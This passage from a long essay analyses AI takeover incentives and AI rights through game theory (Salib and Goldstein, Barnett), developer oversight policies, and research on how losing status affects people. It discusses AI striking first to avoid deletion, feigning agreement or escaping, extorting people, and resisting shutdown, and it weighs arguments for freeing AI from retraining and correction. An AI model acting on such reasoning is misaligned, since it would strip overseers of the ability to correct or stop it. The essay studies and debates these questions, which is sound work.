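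The law today treats such a system as property. Its owner may delete or retrain it at will, and usually has good reason to, because a replacement that shares 80% of the owner's goals is worth more than a system that shares 40%. The AI can't pursue its goals after that, so it has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with this table, in which the first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's:

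| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

"Attack" here means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and the result depends only on their order.

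Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, since it already expects humans to delete it. Humans might instead promise not to delete it while still making it work for them. Salib and Goldstein give this outcome a payoff of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for humans. Both sides have a reason to accept it, because the AI would get only 1,000 by rebelling and humans only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

That solution is fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have too little to divide, because they would need to give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 themselves. The arrangement is also safe only as long as people exploit the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them. And the AI might reasonably doubt the promise, because the more generous it is, the more people lose by keeping it.

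Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. In a single sale, for example, each side might gain 3 if the buyer pays and the seller delivers. Without courts, a cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so nobody trades. If a court can make the cheat pay damages, the cheat gets only 2, so both sides prefer to keep their word.

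A contract in which the two sides promised never to attack each other would be worthless, because the winner of a war wouldn't leave a court in which to sue. Small contracts are different. An AI could provide a vaccine in return for some computing power, then make another such bargain, and courts could enforce each one. A war can happen only once, but trade can go on. After 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could get from a successful attack:

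| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000, over 5,000 |

Trading is now the best reply to a partner who trades. But attacking is still the best reply to an attacker, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, so trade depends on trust. With the payoffs in the table, the more trade is worth, the less trust it needs. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side should trade only when it is about 99.9% sure that the other will too. At 6,000 it need only think the other is more than 50% likely to trade, and at 14,000 a 10% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to become enormous, and they add that granting the rights would signal that people intended to trade.

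The result also depends on trade lasting a long time. Salib and Goldstein write that more exchanges would be needed if the two sides cared less about the future than the present, but this is true only up to a point. If each exchange had a 0.1% chance of being the last, each side could expect about 1,000 exchanges worth 3,000 in total, and attacking would be the better choice. Trade also breaks down if both sides know when it will end, because each has a reason to attack shortly before then and the other can foresee this.

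Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Bales notes that the evidence about trade between countries is more mixed. None of these cases involved a party whose abilities were growing far beyond the other's.

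### When people have little left to sell

An AI could first trade with people for things they own, such as land or computers, but this would give it a reason for peace only until it had bought what it wanted. After that, people would have to offer work. Salib and Goldstein expect AI to become better than people at every task it values, so they rely on comparative advantage. Like Noah Smith, they think comparative advantage can protect people as long as AI is short of something people can live without, such as computer chips. They accept that an AI short of energy instead would do better to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

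Salib and Goldstein suggest several ways to put this off. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, buying weapons or political influence, or getting better at the few things people still did best. Regulators could demand records of how an AI used its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI towards unbeatable power, even if it had not yet hurt anybody. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems the right to reproduce and broad privacy rights, because AI systems could very quickly outnumber people by copying themselves and could use secrecy to hide a dangerous new ability. They are undecided about political rights such as voting.

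Each side must consider the losses from a war as well as the gains from trade. To show why peace is possible, Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and leave the rest to the winner, with each side equally likely to win. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gave them more. But the odds might not stay even. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% and humans 4%. A peaceful settlement could then leave humans with anything between 4% and 24%.

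A partnership has to leave each side better off than it would be if left alone. Escaping a threat isn't enough, since a robber and his victim are both better off when the victim hands over his wallet than when the robber shoots him, and they aren't partners. Salib and Goldstein's trading outcome meets this requirement because each side gets more than the 3,000 it would have had if left alone. An unequal settlement under threat of war might not, even if both sides would be better off than in a war.

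### The case for freeing AI, and objections to it

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, supports similar rights for broader reasons. He expects AI agents with their own goals to appear well before any of them could take over the world. If people can delete such an agent whenever they discover that it disagrees with them, it has a strong reason to pretend to agree or to try to escape. An AI that wanted paperclips and had legal rights could earn money and buy some. Theft and fraud would be bad strategies, because the AI might be imprisoned or switched off and get no paperclips. If an AI completely shared human goals, people would lose little by freeing it, since it could give them its income. Barnett would keep some controls on AI alongside these rights.

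One critic replied that this was like stopping burglars from sneaking around at night by giving them the money. Whatever the law forbids, some AI will want to do. The paperclip AI would get more paperclips by owning property than by owning nothing, but it might get still more by also secretly starting a pandemic. The critic added that most people don't spend their time looking for clever ways to cheat, because they badly want to fit in, but an AI might not have that desire. It might also use its bargaining position to extort people, demanding more as soon as they had paid.

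Barnett answered that people have conflicting aims too, and mostly live in peace because institutions make crime and war unprofitable. He said scholars of war usually blame failed bargaining more than different values. His argument seems right for AI systems of roughly human ability, which could lose a lot if caught. An AI with a business and savings has more to lose than one that expects deletion whatever it does. But rights reduce the temptation to commit serious crimes only if people can detect and punish them, so granting rights can't replace the ability to monitor AI. The objection about extortion is harder to answer, because a very strong AI could extort people openly.

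A partnership would also raise practical difficulties for humans. A company that spent billions of dollars training a system might lose the right to its work once the system qualified for freedom, so the company would have reason to avoid building a system that qualified, or to hide evidence that one did. Somebody would also have to decide whether a million copies of a program were one legal person or a million.

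### Who could hold whom to account

Contract rights would let people and AI systems sue each other, but a court is useful only if it can make the stronger party obey. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which imprisoned rich merchants and took their property. Foreigners who had lent those merchants money couldn't get it back, and they became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchants. An AI would similarly distrust courts that depended entirely on humans, just as people would distrust courts run by machines.

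Humans and AI could settle disputes in shared courts. For about five centuries, until 1870, English law allowed a foreigner on trial to ask for a jury that was half foreign. A panel of human and AI judges could work similarly, with each group explaining to the other why its side felt cheated. But the English crown enforced the verdicts, and a mixed panel would need somebody powerful enough to enforce a ruling against a superintelligence.

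That could be another superintelligence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, describe a simple argument for having many powerful AI systems instead of one. Suppose that any system has a 70% chance of caring about people. With only one system, people face a 30% chance of losing everything. With many, about 70% will care about people, and if all the systems bargain peacefully, the ones that care should be able to secure about 70% of resources. Most people would prefer a safe 70% of resources to a 70% chance of getting everything.

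Cappelen and colleagues then give reasons for doubt. The systems may fight instead of bargaining, and even a few hostile ones may be able to destroy humanity despite the others. The friendly systems may also be weaker, if making an AI safe makes it less capable. The argument also works only if the systems are independent. If several companies train their models in much the same way, one mistake could make all of them hostile, and many systems would offer no more protection than one.

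People would also need some power over their protectors. Luxembourg has only about a thousand soldiers and relies on its NATO allies to defend it. NATO makes decisions by consensus, so Luxembourg has an equal formal say, but it couldn't force the United States to keep its promises. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about deterrence. Countries leave each other alone partly because each can seriously damage the other, but it is not clear that people could deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are.

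Another kind of check would reserve certain decisions for people. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. People might also reserve the decision to change a constitution or to let an AI build its own successor. They can refuse permission without being cleverer than the AI, but they have to know what they are refusing, so Rost's doubts about overrides apply here too.

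A decision reserved for people is also safer if the AI physically can't go ahead without them. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI attacked. The system would only have to make victory very damaging to the AI, not prevent it. They think losing this production would hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people, since most ordinary computing uses simpler hardware. That difference would shrink as hospitals, farms and power grids came to depend on AI. A false alarm could also do great harm, as with the nuclear systems that inspired the idea.

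### Could people catch up?

People might keep their bargaining power by becoming more capable themselves. Salib and Goldstein mention brain–computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine, and argue that AI systems would have a reason to invest in them if enhanced people could do more useful work. Elon Musk has long presented his company Neuralink as a route to symbiosis with AI. Its first user, who is paralysed, controls a computer cursor by thinking. This helps him greatly, but it restores an ability that most people already have.

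A faster connection wouldn't by itself make the brain faster. Licklider called people "noisy, narrow-band devices" in 1960, and computers have improved enormously since then while brains have not. A person joined to a superintelligence could be like the human member of a human-computer chess team after the programs no longer needed help. The pair might be brilliant because the machine was doing nearly all the thinking. If the machine also made the decisions, the person would share in its success without having much control over it. Changing the brain through drugs or genes, or copying a mind into a computer, might avoid this problem, but these methods either have modest effects or are purely hypothetical.

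Enhancement could also divide people. If it were expensive or risky, a small group might keep up with AI while everyone else fell behind both the machines and the enhanced. The enhanced group could represent humanity's interests, but it might find it had more in common with the machines. Even a device that everyone could afford would create a new kind of dependence. A company that could change the software in people's heads would have a more intimate power over them than any landlord or employer, and they would need very strong legal protection before they could call the arrangement a partnership.

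### What developers prescribe now

The companies that build leading AI models currently ask them to accept human authority. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. When Claude's aims conflict, Anthropic wants it to generally put safety first, even above its own ethical judgement. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. The company says this priority applies to the present period of AI development, and that it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases.

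In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and added other values such as honesty and human agency. Its models should serve what people value, under human supervision and within limits that OpenAI sets. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 is blunter about control, which it ranks above a model's capability and independence. Under the code, a model must accept shutdown, and must let a task fail if it can't finish it without getting around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide its work from 2027.

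Under these documents, AI contributes a great deal and people benefit. Nobody knows whether the models benefit too, because nobody knows whether they have interests. Accountability is almost entirely one-sided, since people can correct, retrain or switch off a model, while the model can at most object or refuse.

The best argument for this arrangement is that keeping authority over an AI is easier to reverse than giving it up. If people keep a trustworthy AI under their authority for another ten years, they lose some of the good it could have done but can still free it afterwards, whereas they may never regain authority over an untrustworthy one. Researchers can't yet reliably tell which AIs are trustworthy. Models sometimes resist shutdown in tests, and their stated intentions often don't match what they do. A wise and well-meaning AI would probably understand why people were being careful.

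This argument is weaker if human authority makes conflict more likely. Salib and Goldstein think it does, because an AI whose goals differ from its owner's has nothing to gain by admitting it. People also have a reason to strike early if they expect the AI to become stronger than they are. Salib and Goldstein would therefore rather grant private rights too early than too late, although they recognise that such rights might be hard to take back. If training produces models that accept correction, most of this conflict never starts. Their argument is about what to do if training fails, perhaps without anybody noticing.

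AI systems can also have contract rights while humans keep some authority over them. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, AI systems would own property but would still need human permission to improve themselves. Similarly, a foreign worker may be able to sue an employer for unpaid wages but not be allowed to vote.

Fairness is a separate problem. If AI systems have interests, people who can delete or rewrite them at will have the same kind of unchecked power over them that Sparrow objects to machines having over people. Barnett considers it arbitrary to favour human preferences over those of an AI with an equally sophisticated mind. Salib and Goldstein avoid basing their case on whether AIs matter morally, because philosophers disagree about which beings do and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. An AI's own testimony doesn't help much, because a company that trains a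 model to accept oversight may also be training it to say that it doesn't mind.

Keeping AI subordinate "for now" has no agreed end date, and the side that holds authority decides when it ends. Parents can't extend childhood this way, because the law sets the age at which it ends. People could make a similar commitment to AI by publishing in advance what evidence of trustworthiness would earn a system more freedom, and by letting someone other than its owner judge whether it had met the standard.

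## Why losing rank hurts, and when it does not

AI is likely to overtake people at more and more tasks, whether people keep it subordinate or eventually free it. A village doctor's patients, for example, might start to consult an AI that diagnoses better than she does. If they respect her less, she loses rank. If the health service makes her follow the AI's treatment plans, she loses some control over her life. If patients stop coming, she is no longer needed. She may also mind the loss of uniqueness, now that a machine can do something only people could once do.

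People tend to describe losing rank, control, uniqueness or the role of being needed as a loss of status, but one of these losses can happen without the others. A doctor who has to follow an AI's plans may still have many patients who need her, and a retired doctor may keep everybody's respect although nobody needs her advice. The evidence on each loss also differs. Research on rank includes surveys, laboratory experiments and studies of monkeys, while the best-known research on control comes from offices and nursing homes. Research on being needed mostly concerns unemployment, in which people usually lose money and company as well. Evidence on uniqueness comes mainly from how people react to capable machines.

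### Why people want respect

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, ask whether people want status for its own sake. They define status as prestige, which people grant to someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. They count a motive as fundamental if satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, if it drives many kinds of behaviour, if it isn't a by-product of another motive, and if people everywhere have it. They conclude that the desire for status meets all these conditions. Several standard lists of basic motives leave status out, however, and some researchers think people seek it only because they want to be accepted and liked.

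The broadest evidence in the review is a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. People who felt respected were happier in every region, and respect predicted their positive and negative feelings better than any other need measured. But the survey measured respect partly by asking whether people felt proud of something, and that pride could come from much more than their standing with others.

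In *The Local Ladder Effect* (2011), Anderson, Kraus and colleagues compared respect with income more directly. They first studied 80 members of 12 student groups, such as sororities, and measured status by combining members' ratings of one another and themselves with the leadership posts they had held. Students whose status was one standard deviation higher scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on well-being (β = 0.35). Family income made almost no difference (β = 0.02).

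Happy people may simply attract more respect, so the researchers also ran an online experiment with 228 people. Participants compared themselves with people on either the top or the bottom rung of a pictured ladder. Those who thought about people nobody respected felt roughly half a standard deviation better afterwards than those who thought about widely admired people. Thinking about rich or poor people had no such effect. Another study followed 116 business students from a month before graduation to nine months after it. Those who gained respect in the move to a new workplace became happier, and those who lost it became less happy (β = 0.22), although the students rated both their respect and their happiness themselves, so their mood at the time may have affected both answers.

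Respected people also tend to be liked, so it is unclear how much of this is due to rank. In a sample of 315 American adults, the link between status and well-being shrank from 0.30 to 0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero, once the researchers accounted for how accepted people felt in their groups. The later review nevertheless reports that the link remains after this kind of adjustment. If the link is mostly due to being liked, losing rank to a machine may matter little to people whose friends still want their company.

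The review also deliberately leaves out power and dominance. It provides evidence that respect is a basic need, but not that people need to give orders or belong to the most capable species. A benevolent superintelligence could therefore make all the important decisions while people still got the respect they need from one another.

The definition of status gives more reason for concern, because under it, people respect those who can help them. If an AI gave better help with everything, people might have less reason to admire each other's skills, and they could respect each other less even if everyone stayed polite. This prediction goes well beyond the evidence, and much would depend on what groups care about. A football team respects its best striker because she helps the team win, and an AI that plays better somewhere else doesn't help the team.

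Not caring too much about status may also help. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that people who saw their own status as high had better psychological health, but aspiring to high status was not linked to better health.

### Falling from a high position

Losing status may feel worse than never having had it. The management researchers Jennifer Carson Marr and Stefan Thau examined this in *Falling From Great (And Not So Great) Heights* (2014). The paper describes three studies of university students and baseball players, according to Quartz's *What CEOs can learn from a baseball player's career-ending move*.

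One of the studies used salary arbitration in Major League Baseball. The player and his club each propose a salary and a panel chooses between them, so a player who loses has heard the club argue in detail that he is worth less than he thinks. After losing status, highly regarded players performed worse, while players of low standing performed much as before. Marr and Thau think this is because people with high status experience the loss as a greater threat to their sense of who they are. The British Psychological Society pointed out that this could start a vicious cycle, in which losing status leads to poor work, which lowers status further.

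In *Conflicted About Coworkers*, Marr, Lemay and Park surveyed working adults every week and found that losing status reduced people's engagement with their work more when their co-workers were supportive. Two experiments suggested why. People who lost status in a supportive group had more mixed feelings about their colleagues, which made them anxious in one experiment and hurt in the other.

These results suggest that a superintelligence would hurt eminent people most. A celebrated surgeon might take the loss of rank badly, while a porter who never expected to be the cleverest person at the hospital might hardly notice. Kindness and encouragement from an AI might not comfort the surgeon, although Marr and colleagues studied support from human co-workers, whose opinions people have more reason to care about than an AI's.

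But the baseball players and students lost status while others around them kept theirs. If AI overtook every surgeon in the same year, the celebrated one would still be the best human surgeon her colleagues knew. The research also covers only weeks or a few seasons, so it can't show whether people would still feel the loss after twenty years, or whether their children would feel it at all.

### Whom people compare themselves with

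The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in 1930 that "beggars do not envy millionaires" but do envy more successful beggars. The studies in the 2015 review mostly support his view that the people nearby matter. In England, for example, people who earned more than others in their area of about 5,000 people were more satisfied with their lives. Studies of neighbourhoods in Denmark and of counties in the United States found similar patterns.

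Losing a job makes most people less happy, but it does more harm when their partner and neighbours are working. Anderson and colleagues suggest that being the only jobless person in a community is an especially severe loss of status. On this account, AI would hurt people most while it had replaced only some workers. A man whose neighbours had all stopped working too would have less reason to feel ashamed than one who watched his neighbours leave for work every morning. He might still miss being needed, but researchers can't easily separate the effect of that loss from the effects of losing income or of the embarrassment of explaining that he is unemployed.

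People can also choose which comparisons to take seriously. Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist who has studied baboons for decades, gives the example of a man in a low-prestige job who cares most about being a deacon in his church. Most people belong to several groups and tend to value the one where they rank highest. An AI that proves theorems doesn't lower the deacon's standing in his church.

People would therefore be less likely to envy a superior AI if it stayed out of their own circles, just as a beggar may envy a millionaire less than a more successful beggar. An AI that works in a distant laboratory may impress a junior lawyer without bothering her. But if her firm gives an AI the interesting cases and her boss starts asking it for advice, the AI is getting the respect she wanted, and she may well see it as a rival. Whether losing a place to a machine hurts more than losing it to a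 person is a separate question.

Distant comparisons may matter more than Russell thought. *Subjective Social Status and Well-Being* (2015) asked people to judge their standing in nearby groups and in wider, more abstract ones, and found that the two judgements were distinct. Standing in the wider groups better predicted depression, life satisfaction and self-esteem. But participants compared themselves only with other people, not with something that could outperform all of humanity.

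### Low rank among primates

People who expect subordination to make humans ill often point to monkeys. In the 1950s researchers thought that high rank was more stressful, and by the 1960s most had decided that low rank was. Sapolsky, in *The Influence of Social Hierarchy on Primate Health* (2005), argues that both generalisations are wrong. The most stressful rank differs between species, and even between groups of the same species, because it depends on how the animals live:

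| Conditions in the group | Animals under most stress |
|---|---|
| Leaders often fight to keep their rank | High-ranking |
| Leaders keep their rank by intimidation | Low-ranking |
| Ranks are changing | High-ranking |
| Ranks are very stable | Low-ranking |
| Low-ranking animals can't easily avoid leaders | Low-ranking |
| Low-ranking animals can easily avoid leaders | No clear pattern |
| Resources and support are shared fairly evenly | No clear pattern |

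Dominant wolves have higher levels of stress hormones than their subordinates in the wild, but lower levels in captivity, where the subordinates can't get away from them. Among marmosets, the females who don't breed are mostly younger sisters who help raise the young while waiting their turn. They show no more signs of stress than the breeding female. A comparison across primate species found that three conditions together predicted high stress hormones in subordinates: frequent stressful encounters, little social support and few relatives nearby.

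A benevolent superintelligence wouldn't attack people, threaten them or keep them from their families. In these respects, humans below it could be like the younger marmosets, although they wouldn't be waiting for a turn at the top. They might also be unable to get away from it, which the captive wolves suggest could be harmful. But those wolves were trying to avoid animals that harassed them, and people who can't avoid a helpful AI may only find it tiresome.

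The threat of losing rank may be worse than the loss itself. *Of Baboons and Men* (2014), by Sapolsky and the epidemiologist Michael Marmot, reports that male baboons had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood when they began losing encounters to the male ranked just below them, but not when they began beating the male just above. Fights and injuries were equally common in both situations, so the threat of demotion itself seems to have caused the difference. If humans react similarly, the years in which AI was overtaking people would be harder than the settled period afterwards. But a baboon that drops in rank gets worse resting places and fewer chances to mate, and people under a benevolent superintelligence might lose nothing of that kind.

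### Monkeys whose rank researchers changed

In the wild, an animal may have low rank because it is unhealthy, rather than the reverse. Snyder-Mackler and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by assigning ranks to 45 female rhesus macaques. They built nine groups of five by adding one monkey at a time, because earlier arrivals usually rank above later ones. After a year, they put monkeys of similar rank together in new groups, which forced new hierarchies to form, and followed them for another year.

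Low rank changed how the monkeys' immune cells worked. In natural killer cells, which attack infected cells, rank affected the activity of 1,676 genes. When the researchers exposed blood samples to a molecule from bacteria, cells from low-ranking monkeys showed a stronger inflammatory response. After the reshuffle, most of the effects matched a monkey's new rank, so they were largely reversible.

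Low-ranking monkeys suffered more harassment and took part in less grooming, which is how macaques keep up friendly relations. In the natural killer cells, grooming helped explain the effect of rank on a third of the affected genes, and harassment on about 8%. In another type of immune cell, the two mattered about equally. So at least part of the harm came from a lack of friendly contact, and a benevolent superintelligence would have no reason to deprive people of friendly contact with one another.

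A later experiment with the same method found that rank had a lasting effect. Barroso-Batista, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive immune responses to vaccination reflect social status at first exposure*, gave 47 macaques a flu vaccine. Antibody responses were about 1.5 times as strong in the top quarter of the hierarchy as in the bottom quarter. A year later, after their ranks were reshuffled, the monkeys had a booster. Their rank at the first vaccination still predicted their response, but their new rank didn't clearly predict it. In a second test of protective antibodies, higher-ranking monkeys also had a stronger response after the first vaccination, but the difference could have been due to chance.

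The effects don't appear in every study. *Effects of Lifelong Low Social Status on Inflammatory Markers* (2026) followed 27 female macaques from infancy to adulthood and found no clear difference by rank in inflammation or cortisol. It measured ordinary blood levels, whereas the 2016 experiment found its strongest effects when it challenged the immune system.

Together these experiments make a good case that rank can affect the body, at least in female macaques. But the low-ranking monkeys faced threats and exclusion, and the power that Sparrow and Pettit worry about can exist without either. Testing that kind of power in macaques would require a leader that never threatened the others and groomed them all, which these experiments did not have.

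### What the civil servants do and don't show

The best-known human evidence comes from British civil servants. The first Whitehall study covered 17,530 men in London, all with stable jobs and access to free health care. *Biology and Health Inequality* (Brunner, 2007) reports that over ten years, men in clerical jobs were 2.2 times as likely to die of heart disease as senior administrators, and the professional and executive staff in between were 1.6 times as likely. Smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and other familiar risks explained only about a third of the difference in risk between grades.

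The risk rose with each step down in rank. Even fairly senior people with comfortable lives did worse than those just above them, so poverty alone can't explain the pattern. A second study, Whitehall II, began in 1985 with 10,308 men and women and looked for other causes. One candidate was job control, meaning how much say people have over what they do at work and how they do it. Among men, job control, health habits and a measure of how the nervous system regulates the heart together accounted for the whole gradient in metabolic syndrome, a cluster of warning signs for heart disease. Brunner cautions that this analysis compared people at one point in time and so can't establish a cause.

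In *The Long Reach of Childhood Health and Circumstance*, the economists Case and Paxson (2010) used the Whitehall II data to argue that causation runs mostly from health to rank. Civil servants in higher grades reported better health, but the link between health and current grade disappeared when Case and Paxson added each person's *future* grade to the analysis. A promotion several years from now can hardly explain why someone is healthy today, whereas good health today could help her get promoted. When they looked at changes within the same people over time, a change in grade didn't predict later health, but good health did predict a higher grade later.

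They also traced some of the difference back to childhood. Taller people, who had often been healthier and better fed as children, started in higher grades and got more promotions. People who had spent at least four weeks in hospital as children started lower.

Case and Paxson point out that their only measure of health was people's ratings of their own. Heart disease also takes decades to develop, so a study of changes over a few years could easily miss slow damage. Marmot and Sapolsky accept that poor health can lower people's position, but they think social circumstances also have a powerful effect on health, and they cite the animal work as support. The macaque experiments rule out poor health as the cause of low rank among the monkeys, but they can't show how much of the health gradient among civil servants is due to rank affecting health.

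For a world with a superintelligence in it, the prediction depends on who is right about the cause:

- If low rank among colleagues makes people ill, an AI above everybody might change little, because the clerk would still be as far below the administrator as before.
- If lack of control makes people ill, everybody could suffer, including the administrator, once the AI made the decisions.
- If the gradient mostly reflects childhood and earlier health, AI rule wouldn't affect it much in either direction.

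The Whitehall studies provide very little evidence about losing rank, since the civil service rarely demotes anybody. They compare people who reached different ranks, whereas humanity would lose a rank it already held if a superintelligence overtook it.

### Good care without control

Sapolsky told Science News that subordinate primates and people at the bottom of society both have "remarkably little control and predictability". Rank and control usually go together, so most research can't show which one matters. Two small experiments from 1976 come closer to showing this, because they changed how much control people had while leaving their rank and the care they received much the same.

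The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. On one floor, the administrator reminded residents that they were responsible for arranging their rooms and deciding how to spend their time. They could choose a plant to look after and which evening to watch a film. On the other floor, the administrator told residents that the staff wanted to make them happy and would take care of things. These residents also got a plant, but the nurses watered it, and the staff told them which evening they would see the film.

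After three weeks, nurses who didn't know the purpose of the experiment judged that 93% of the residents with more responsibility had improved. On the other floor, they judged that 21% had improved and 71% had got worse. Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents with more responsibility had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor.

Richard Schulz ran an experiment with 40 residents of a retirement home, in which students visited some of them for about two months. One group decided when the students came and how long they stayed. A second had the same number of visits and knew about them in advance but couldn't choose their timing or length. A third had unannounced visits, and a fourth had none. Residents who chose their visits did better than those who had unannounced visits or no visits, but those who only knew when to expect the students did just as well as those who chose.

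Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up over the next few years and found that the residents who had benefited most had declined after the visits ended, while the others had stayed much the same. People who gain some control and then lose it may end up worse off than people who never had it. These residents may also simply have missed the students.

Neither experiment is strong evidence. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors rather than individual residents to each treatment, so a good nurse or a quarrel on one floor could have affected the results. A visible decline in 71% of residents within three weeks is also a little hard to attribute to someone else watering their plants. The difference in deaths was large, but with so few people, chance alone would produce one at least that large about 9% of the time. Langer and Rodin had to publish a correction because a calculation error had made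 the result look much more certain. Schulz had only ten residents in each group.

A resident who waters a plant has some control, but she also has something that depends on her. If she does better, it may be because she is needed rather than because she has control.

Despite these faults, the second floor of Langer and Rodin's nursing home is about the closest thing to an experiment on life under a benevolent superintelligence. The staff were kind and met the residents' needs but left them little to decide. If the result is right, people who are well cared for but have little to decide may slowly give up.

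The same experiment suggests that a small remedy might be enough. The residents who improved got a plant, a film and some encouragement, but they didn't run the home, set its budget or choose its staff. The administrator could have taken everything back at any time, so in Pettit's terms he dominated both floors equally. A superintelligence could give people far more choice than this over their homes, work and friendships while keeping every large decision for itself, and they might feel fine. Schulz's results suggest that telling people in advance what it was going to do could also help. Sparrow would say that these people were still unfree, and the results of both experiments are consistent with that view.

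These findings may not apply to healthy adults. The residents were old, many were frail, and they had already given up their houses and much of their independence, so a small choice may have meant more to them than it would to a thirty-year-old. Younger people might react to losing control with anger instead of decline, and they have much more to lose. None of the residents had seen humanity lose control of the world to something else.

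## Does a blow to humanity's standing hurt individuals?

If AI overtakes humanity, a person may keep her job, friends and rank at work, but still belong to a species that is no longer the cleverest on Earth. Sigmund Freud thought people took such losses badly. In *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis* (1917), he argued that science had wounded humanity's self-love three times. Copernicus showed that the Earth was not at the centre of the universe, a position people had taken as a sign that they were lords of the world. Darwin showed that humans, who had claimed a divine origin and denied that animals could reason, descend from other animals. The third wound, which Freud thought the most painful, came from his own field, psychoanalysis, which taught that much of the mind is unconscious and that the ego "is not master in its own house."

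Freud wanted to explain why so many people disliked psychoanalysis, and he claimed that it wounded their pride. The claim is hard to test because rejecting the theory could itself look like a sign of wounded pride. People can use the same argument about AI. A person who doubts that a chatbot understands anything may be protecting her pride, or she may have a good reason, and we can't tell which from Freud's argument.

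Several writers have since proposed AI as a fourth wound. Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr call it a potential "metaphysical humiliation". They mention AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, and the possibility that a conscious AI would have the kind of freedom Jean-Paul Sartre attributed to humans. They also cite Sophia, a robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship. AlphaZero's results are by far the best evidence of the three, since nobody has shown that an AI is conscious and Sophia's citizenship was mostly publicity. Fleischhacker and colleagues leave open whether AI will humiliate humanity.

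Some individuals do feel the blow. In 2014 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Google engineers that he was terrified of a program that composed in the style of Chopin, as Melanie Mitchell recounts in her 2019 book on AI. He feared that cleverer machines would make people into relics. But Hofstadter had written decades earlier that a program would have to live and suffer in the world before it could produce such music. The program threatened a belief he cared about deeply, so he had much more to lose than a listener who had never wondered where Chopin's music came from.

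### People who already had superiors

Copernicus demoted humanity by moving the Earth from the centre of the universe only if the centre was a place of honour. Medieval universities taught Aristotle's physics, in which heavy, perishable matter sinks to the centre and the perfect heavens turn high above it. Dante put the Devil at the centre of the Earth. In the sixteenth century, Montaigne described humans as lodged in the dirt of the world, on the lowest floor of the house. When Galileo argued in 1610 that the Earth moves and shines more brightly than the Moon, he added that it was not the place where the universe's refuse collects, and he seems to have expected his readers to welcome this.

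Medieval Christians had other reasons to feel important. They believed that God had made the world largely for human use and had been born as a human on Earth. A person could think the centre of the universe was a dirty place and still believe that God was watching it closely. So Freud may have been right that the new astronomy upset people, but probably not because they lost their central position.

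People also disagreed about whether Darwin had insulted them. According to Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud*, the historian Gabriel Finkelstein traces Freud's comparison to the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, who called Darwin the Copernicus of the organic world after Darwin died in 1882. Du Bois-Reymond did not find Darwin's work humiliating. He thought people had wrongly set themselves apart from the other animals, and that Darwin had put man in "his proper place at the head of his brethren."

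Freud noticed that children are not offended by their likeness to animals, and that peoples who worship totems willingly claim an animal as an ancestor. He concluded that people learn their pride in being superior to animals. If he was right, children who grow up with superhuman AI may never acquire the pride that such AI would wound.

Angels are probably the closest historical parallel to superintelligence. In the medieval picture of the universe that C. S. Lewis described in *The Discarded Image* (1964), nine orders of angels stood between humanity and God, all more intelligent than any human. Educated Christians held this view for centuries, and it evidently didn't stop them from taking pride in their scholarship or their cathedrals. People can therefore believe that they are the least intelligent rational beings without being demoralized by it.

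However, these Christians also believed that God loved them and that the angels were on their side. They hardly ever had to compare their work with an angel's, because angels didn't compete with them for promotions or do their jobs better and faster. People who use AI at work may face such comparisons every day.

The philosopher Schopenhauer had already written about unconscious forces in the mind without provoking much hostility. Freud argued that psychoanalysis provoked more because its evidence "touches every individual personally". On this view, an AI that corrects people's letters would hurt more people than an AI they only read about, which fits the evidence on whom people compare themselves with.

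### What people value after reading about AI

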